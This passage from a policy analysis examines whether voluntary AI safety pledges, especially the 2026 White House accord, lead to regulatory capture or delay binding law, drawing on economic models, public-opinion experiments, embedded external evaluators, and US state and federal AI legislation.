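The reply explains why governments listen to companies, but it does not show that the companies are any more impartial. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes policymakers who recognise their own ignorance and turn for help to dominant firms that "are not disinterested". The paper is warning about legislation, since lawmakers in a hurry to protect the public may pass rules that the industry has shaped. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and argues against a central government regulator. It maintains that teachers, lawyers, doctors and media companies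 could lobby such a body to protect themselves from AI, and that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

Both papers are right that a statute does not rule out capture. But legislators vote on a statute in public, and courts can review how an agency applies it. Outsiders have much less to contest when a pledge is negotiated at a meeting. The practical answer to the shortage of expertise is to pay for more of it outside industry. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical capacity in government and funding academics and auditors independently.

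### The accord and the confidential framework

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, makes the clearest capture argument about the 2026 accord. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), he argues that it leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Euronews contrasts the accord with the EU's approach in its 2026 headline, *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves*.

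The timetable agreed in December supports Wheeler's argument. It sets dates for the internal standards but leaves their content to the companies. External auditing does not solve this problem, because even a scrupulous auditor will pass a company that meets a weak standard.

Critics of this kind don't necessarily object to companies writing a first draft of the standards. At the G7 meeting in June 2026, AI executives proposed a common standards-setting framework in which governments would share some oversight with the companies. *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), a commentary from the think tank Brookings, where Wheeler also publishes, recommends that leaders accept the offer but include governments and civil society in the process and make the results enforceable. Google, Amazon and Meta fund Brookings, according to a disclosure beneath Wheeler's *The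 empty national AI policy framework*. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared that such funding shapes what think tanks publish, though Brookings still criticised an accord that two of these donors had signed.

The other dispute is over the government's confidential framework for reviewing AI models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a process for leading AI companies to share advanced models with the government voluntarily. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House denied overseeing all new models. In August the government met major AI companies to clear up the confusion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, did not know whether they could submit their models. Some feared that customers would switch to closed models that seemed to have government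 approval.

On 9 September, 28 organisations, including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), sent President Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework. They accepted that the government might withhold some portions for security or confidentiality, but they wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure. They wrote that sharing these only with the largest companies "may unduly influence market structure, enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models. The signatories ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for free markets, so people who want more regulation were not the only ones who distrusted the arrangement.

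Economists since George Stigler in 1971 have worried about this kind of capture, in which established firms welcome rules that keep newcomers out. Most of Wei and colleagues' experts instead feared rules that were too weak, and only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. The coalition's "may" is important because secrecy would make favouritism easier and harder to detect, but it doesn't prove that anyone received a favour.

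Some evidence suggests that companies are not fully in charge. The Center for American Progress, which signed the letter, has also described the Trump administration using export controls against Anthropic. OpenAI then agreed to a government request to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 model. The center argues that a programme is voluntary "in name only" when the government punishes companies for refusing. If that is right, officials were dictating terms to the industry, at least on when it could release models. This doesn't rule out capture on other issues, since a government can bully a company over one decision and defer to it on another.

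### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, the evaluator that tracks safety frameworks, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators that each work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

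These arrangements come close to what AI Now asked for in 2018, which was for outside experts to audit and publish their findings. They also answer part of the complaint about expertise, since outsiders can now see what the company's staff see. Because Anthropic cannot block a critical report, it has less control over what the public learns.

The companies nevertheless chose the evaluators and agreed to let them in. Anthropic compares its METR visitors to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners work for a public authority that can order a bank to change its conduct. METR can publish a finding but has no announced power to delay a model, which is the kind of power Sam Gregory wanted for Google's council in 2019. Outside readers also cannot tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or hides something embarrassing.

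Evaluators may also become too close to the people they examine. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), which proposes that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services, acknowledges that the regulators might collude with those companies. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees saw a subtler danger in auditors and companies attending the same events, and working in the same office would presumably increase it. Embedded evaluation therefore meets the demand for outside scrutiny fairly well, at least in METR's case, but only partly meets the demand for independent oversight. A law could provide much of the missing independence by guaranteeing evaluators access and letting a public body choose them.

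### Telling capture from consultation

Governments routinely ask companies how their products work before regulating those products. A critic who says this consultation has become capture needs to show that the companies changed the outcome and that the change served them at the public's expense.

Drafts are the best place to look for evidence that companies set their own standards. Köver and Fanta identified the words that industry members wanted removed from the EU's ethics guidelines, and the final text no longer contained them. Similar records for the White House pledges would show what officials first asked for, what the companies refused, and whether anyone else had a chance to object. Critics would still have to explain why a particular deletion harmed the public, since not every deletion does.

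It also helps to know how much a promise required a company to change. Wang and colleagues suspected that the 2023 commitments already suited the first seven signatories. That would be expected if the companies had written their own terms, but also if the government had picked sensible practices and asked everyone to copy them. A rule that the leading companies opposed and then had to follow would be much harder to explain as capture. If the companies publish the internal standards that the accord requires, anyone can check how far those standards go beyond what each company was already doing.

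## Do voluntary pledges delay binding law?

Adam Cantwell-Corn called voluntary regulation a way to "stave off mandatory regulation". That is true of a particular pledge only if a law would have come sooner, or been more likely, without it. A pledge could prevent or delay a law by making the problem seem less urgent, by taking up time legislators would otherwise have spent on a bill, or by giving a bill's opponents an alternative to point to. A pledge that companies keep should do this more effectively than one they break, because a public breach tends to revive the demand for legislation.

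### A model from pollution policy

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) formalises this argument for pollution. In the model, companies first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise and campaign for a law, which takes money and effort. If they do, both sides spend money to influence how strict the law will be. Because the companies move first, they can clean up just enough that campaigning is no longer worthwhile for consumers.

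Suppose a law is worth 100 to the public and winning it takes 60 worth of campaigning. Without a pledge, campaigning leaves the public 40 better off, so people campaign. If companies pledge measures worth 41, the law would add only 59, less than the 60 needed to win it, so the campaign ends. The public then has 41 instead of 40. But if the companies drop the measures after the campaign ends, the public has nothing, 40 less than if it had campaigned.

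That last step goes beyond the paper, which models self-regulation as something companies have already done, such as cutting emissions, rather than a promise to do it later. Maxwell and colleagues therefore find conditions under which forestalling a law leaves both sides better off, counting what they would have spent on politics. Critics of AI pledges can use the model to explain why companies volunteer, but the claim that companies then break their promises is the critics' own addition. Critics could also object to treating the public as a single campaigner. A few organisations usually pay most of the 60, but people who paid nothing would also have benefited from the law, and they lose from the bargain even when the companies keep it.

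This also explains why pledges tend to appear when a law looks possible. If a scandal cuts the cost of campaigning in the same example from 60 to 30, measures worth 41 no longer prevent a campaign, and the companies must offer more than 70. Maxwell and colleagues found some support for this in data on toxic chemicals. Companies reduced their releases when membership of conservation groups, used as a measure of the threat of regulation, went up. That is evidence that the threat of a law produces voluntary action, but not that voluntary action then stopped the law. Companies may also have other reasons to volunteer. Lyon's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* mentions the theory that pollution is a symptom of waste, so reducing it saves money. Similarly, an AI company that protects its model weights also protects its own property.

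Georgy Egorov and Bård Harstad later modelled delay directly. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), they study how regulation, self-regulation and boycotts interact over time, and conclude that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but "also leads to delays". This clearly supports critics of pledges, though the result comes from a model and not from measurements of any industry.

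Government-sponsored pledges may be a result of the failure to pass binding law, rather than a cause of it. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considered schemes in which officials give companies modest help and good publicity for meeting environmental goals. He argued that these may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has already made a tax impossible. The White House pledges of 2023 and 2026 closely resemble such schemes. If his explanation applies to them, there would be a pledge and no law, as the critics predict, but political deadlock would have led to the pledge.

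### What the experiments found

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* ("preempt" here means "forestall"), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether companies' voluntary environmental programmes change how much regulation people want. They ran experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, the groups whose demands might lead to a law. The bird conservation group Audubon helped them reach the activists.

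Relatively modest programmes dissuaded voters, activists and officials from seeking much stricter rules. The effect on activists and officials is more troubling, since one might expect people who work on a subject to be harder to placate than voters. Malhotra explained in an article for Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2019) that companies may be signalling that they are solving the problem themselves and that onerous regulation is unnecessary.

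The effects were strongest when every company in an industry joined. This suggests that the 2026 accord, without Amazon and Microsoft, would reassure people less than a pledge from the whole industry. The result also gives companies a reason to recruit their competitors. Campaign groups want more companies to sign too, though for the opposite purpose.

In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019), David Dana and Janice Nadler report two experiments that found the opposite effect. A company's announcement that it is changing its practices can increase support for a law requiring the same practices, though the effect differs by people's political orientation. The two findings are compatible. A company that adopts a practice shows that it is feasible, which helps the case for a law requiring that practice but may weaken the case for a law requiring much more. If the same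 holds for AI, pledges to publish safety frameworks would help bills that mandate frameworks and hurt bills that would let a regulator block a model.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether AI pledges lower demand for regulation. Researchers could do this cheaply by describing the accord to a random half of a sample of voters or congressional staff, then asking everyone in the sample whether they support a mandatory safety board. The environmental studies make the effect plausible, but they measured stated preferences soon after people read about a programme, not votes in a legislature. People's views of AI also depend on incidents and warnings that could easily outweigh the effect of a pledge.

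### AI Now and the Senate forums

The best-known accusation of delay in American AI policy concerns Congress. In late 2023, senators led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held nine "insight forums" with technology executives, researchers and advocates, and in May 2024 they published a policy roadmap. AI Now's directors, Kak and Myers West, responded that the forums had "functioned as a stalling tactic" and that the closed-door, industry-dominated process had diverted momentum away from regulation. They called the roadmap's proposals "no substitute for enforceable law" and objected to its plan for $32 billion in public research spending, which they feared would strengthen the companies that own AI infrastructure.

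Kak and Myers West argue that Schumer's forums took up time Congress could have spent legislating. This is consistent with Congress passing no general AI safety law that session. Their word "functioned" describes the forums' effect, so they don't have to prove that Schumer intended to stall. But they did not name a bill that would have passed without the forums. The forums were also not a company pledge, although similar companies took part in both. The episode is better evidence for the wider complaint that consultation can replace decision-making than for the claim that voluntary commitments forestall law.

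### The day of the accord

On 29 September 2026, as company leaders met President Trump at the White House, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes its terms. The board would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of the most advanced models would have to:

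- give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release;
- put safety plans in place;
- report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

Warner asked for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Cruz said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily. He did not mention the accord in his reported reasons. The bill had no number yet, and its supporters had not shown that they had the votes to pass it without unanimous consent. Two days later, Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported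 that Warner would keep pursuing the bill.

The House speaker, Mike Johnson, gave the critics better evidence. After the White House meeting, he committed to no legislation, and when asked in effect what Congress would do, he promoted the industry's "statement of principles". This is very close to the critics' description of a legislative leader pointing to a pledge when asked about a law.

But Johnson already held that view before the accord. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said of the companies two weeks earlier, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The accord did not turn him against regulation, but it gave him something to cite, which may matter if it persuades undecided colleagues.

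Other members of Congress treated voluntary steps as a starting point for legislation. Senator Thom Tillis wanted companies to work out rules for themselves first, and said Congress "could codify some of them". Senator Josh Hawley was glad that the administration was already doing some testing informally, and wanted a law to "firm it up". Andy Kim mentioned steps some companies had taken when he argued for Warner's bill on the Senate floor. Brian Schatz, by contrast, doubted that the companies would put safety ahead of shareholders' profit, given their coming share offerings.

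### Laws that came after the promises

The EU's AI Act shows that soft commitments do not reliably forestall binding law. The European Commission proposed the Act two years after the guidelines that Wagner had criticised, and its preamble refers to those guidelines and their principles. Bans on a few uses, including some kinds of social scoring, have applied since February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

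The EU example is limited evidence because the guidelines were not a company pledge, and nobody knows whether the Commission would have proposed a law sooner without them. The EU has also postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission argued that technical standards and other support were not ready. Companies had lobbied for more time and got it without making a new pledge.

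The state laws are a closer test because they cover many of the same companies and promises. On 29 September 2025, a year before the accord, Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. In the bill's findings, the legislature acknowledged that major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but added that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. In this case, legislators could model the law on the pledge, and uneven compliance gave them a reason to make it compulsory.

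OpenAI tried to substitute voluntary agreements for state law. In August 2025, it wrote to Governor Newsom proposing that California treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Newsom signed SB 53 the next month.

New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. The version legislators passed in June would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition, lowered the fines and brought the act much closer to California's.

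| Law | Main duties for developers of advanced models | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Document models; for the most powerful, assess and reduce serious risks | Model duties apply; main high-risk system duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents, generally within 15 days | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
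| New York RAISE Act | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

These laws count heavily against the claim that pledges stop legislation, but less against the more modest claim that pledges limit what legislation requires. Both state laws require roughly the disclosures that the Seoul signatories had already promised. The signatories had also promised not to deploy a model whose risks exceeded their own thresholds, but neither law contains a general ban on doing so. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, but his stated objection was that it singled out the largest models without regard to where people used them. Industry lobbying and the fear of driving companies out of the state could explain the weaker laws just as well as the pledges do.

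### The fight over federal preemption

Congress could still displace the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Neither the vote nor the order relied on companies' promises.

The later proposals offer federal duties in exchange for overriding state laws. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group told reporters the draft did too little about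 the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft in September went further on both federal duties and preemption. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, and to let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws.

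This dispute has slowed federal legislation independently of the pledges. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes displacing state laws if the federal standard is too weak, while Cruz wants any federal standard to address those laws. No federal statute has yet displaced SB 53 or the RAISE Act. If Congress displaced them with a law that had few requirements, voluntary promises would again govern much of what the states had tried to regulate.

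### The case for soft law

Supporters of the 2023 pledge first pointed to speed. Castro and Omaar, of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, said that voluntary commitments can be "created and refined much faster" than legislation. The EU took more than three years to bring its AI Act from proposal into force, so they were right that commitments can be created faster. But they were too hopeful about refinement, because the 2026 accord no longer covered bias and privacy.

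Speed is a good reason to have a pledge while legislators write a law, but Castro and Omaar used the pledge to argue against a particular bill. In a statement praising the pledge, they asked the Biden administration to encourage the EU to follow its lead and avoid "heavy-handed regulations", naming the proposed AI Act. This is a clear example of the mechanism critics describe, although the attempt failed and the EU passed the Act.

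Brandie Nonnecke, then at the University of California, Berkeley, defended the pledges as a way to strengthen enforcement. In *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023), she pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission can already act against deceptive and unfair business practices, and that the promised tests and reports would give it evidence. Her argument extends easily to broken pledges, although she did not quite say that breaking one is itself deceptive. The commission has long brought cases against companies that break their published privacy policies. A company that promises outside testing, skips it and lets customers believe it took place might face a similar case.

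The extension works best for specific promises, because it would be hard to prove that a company deceived anyone by failing to do something it had promised only "generally". It also depends on the commission choosing to sue. SB 53 offers a firmer basis, because it prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office announced a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The case could show how much legal weight a company's public assurances about safety carry.

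Nonnecke also argued that mandatory disclosure may be unconstitutional. In *Washington Post v. McManus*, a federal court struck down a Maryland law that made online platforms publish information about political advertisements, because it compelled speech. A voluntary promise avoids that problem. She acknowledged that she was settling for voluntary commitments because party politics so often blocks American legislation that the commitments "may well be the strongest possible steps". Lyon gives the same explanation for such agreements, but Nonnecke supports them.

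### Why Congress has not acted

The timing in 2026 favours that explanation. Gold's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) reported trouble in the Senate negotiations more than two weeks before the accord. The day before the signing, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described Congress and Trump as unlikely to act, and a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only plausible one before the elections. Early the next morning, before the company leaders met Trump, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled. Cruz told them that there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill and that he was frustrated. The pledge cannot have caused the deadlock, because the deadlock came first, but the planned White House meeting had been public knowledge since mid-September and might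 have removed some pressure to compromise.

Trump's opposition is an even simpler explanation. In September he called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Many Republicans were unlikely to defy him shortly before an election, whatever the companies had promised.

Some AI executives have called for regulation, which seems at odds with using pledges to prevent it. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described increasingly urgent industry warnings meeting "political intransigence" in Washington, and PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026) noted calls from prominent AI leaders for stronger government oversight. But asking for regulation carries little risk when Congress is unlikely to pass any, and a chief executive may want a federal law mainly because it would override stricter state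 ones. A company's support for a particular bill that would constrain it is a more useful test. Anthropic met that test when it endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, though the bill required little that Anthropic was not already doing.

Smith and colleagues (2026) write in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January, following the November 2026 elections. They expect the patchwork of state laws to persist but think a federal standard is possible. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) points out that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. If Trump vetoes one and cites the accord as his reason, the critics will have much better evidence than they have now that voluntary pledges delay binding law, though he might have vetoed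 the bill without the accord.
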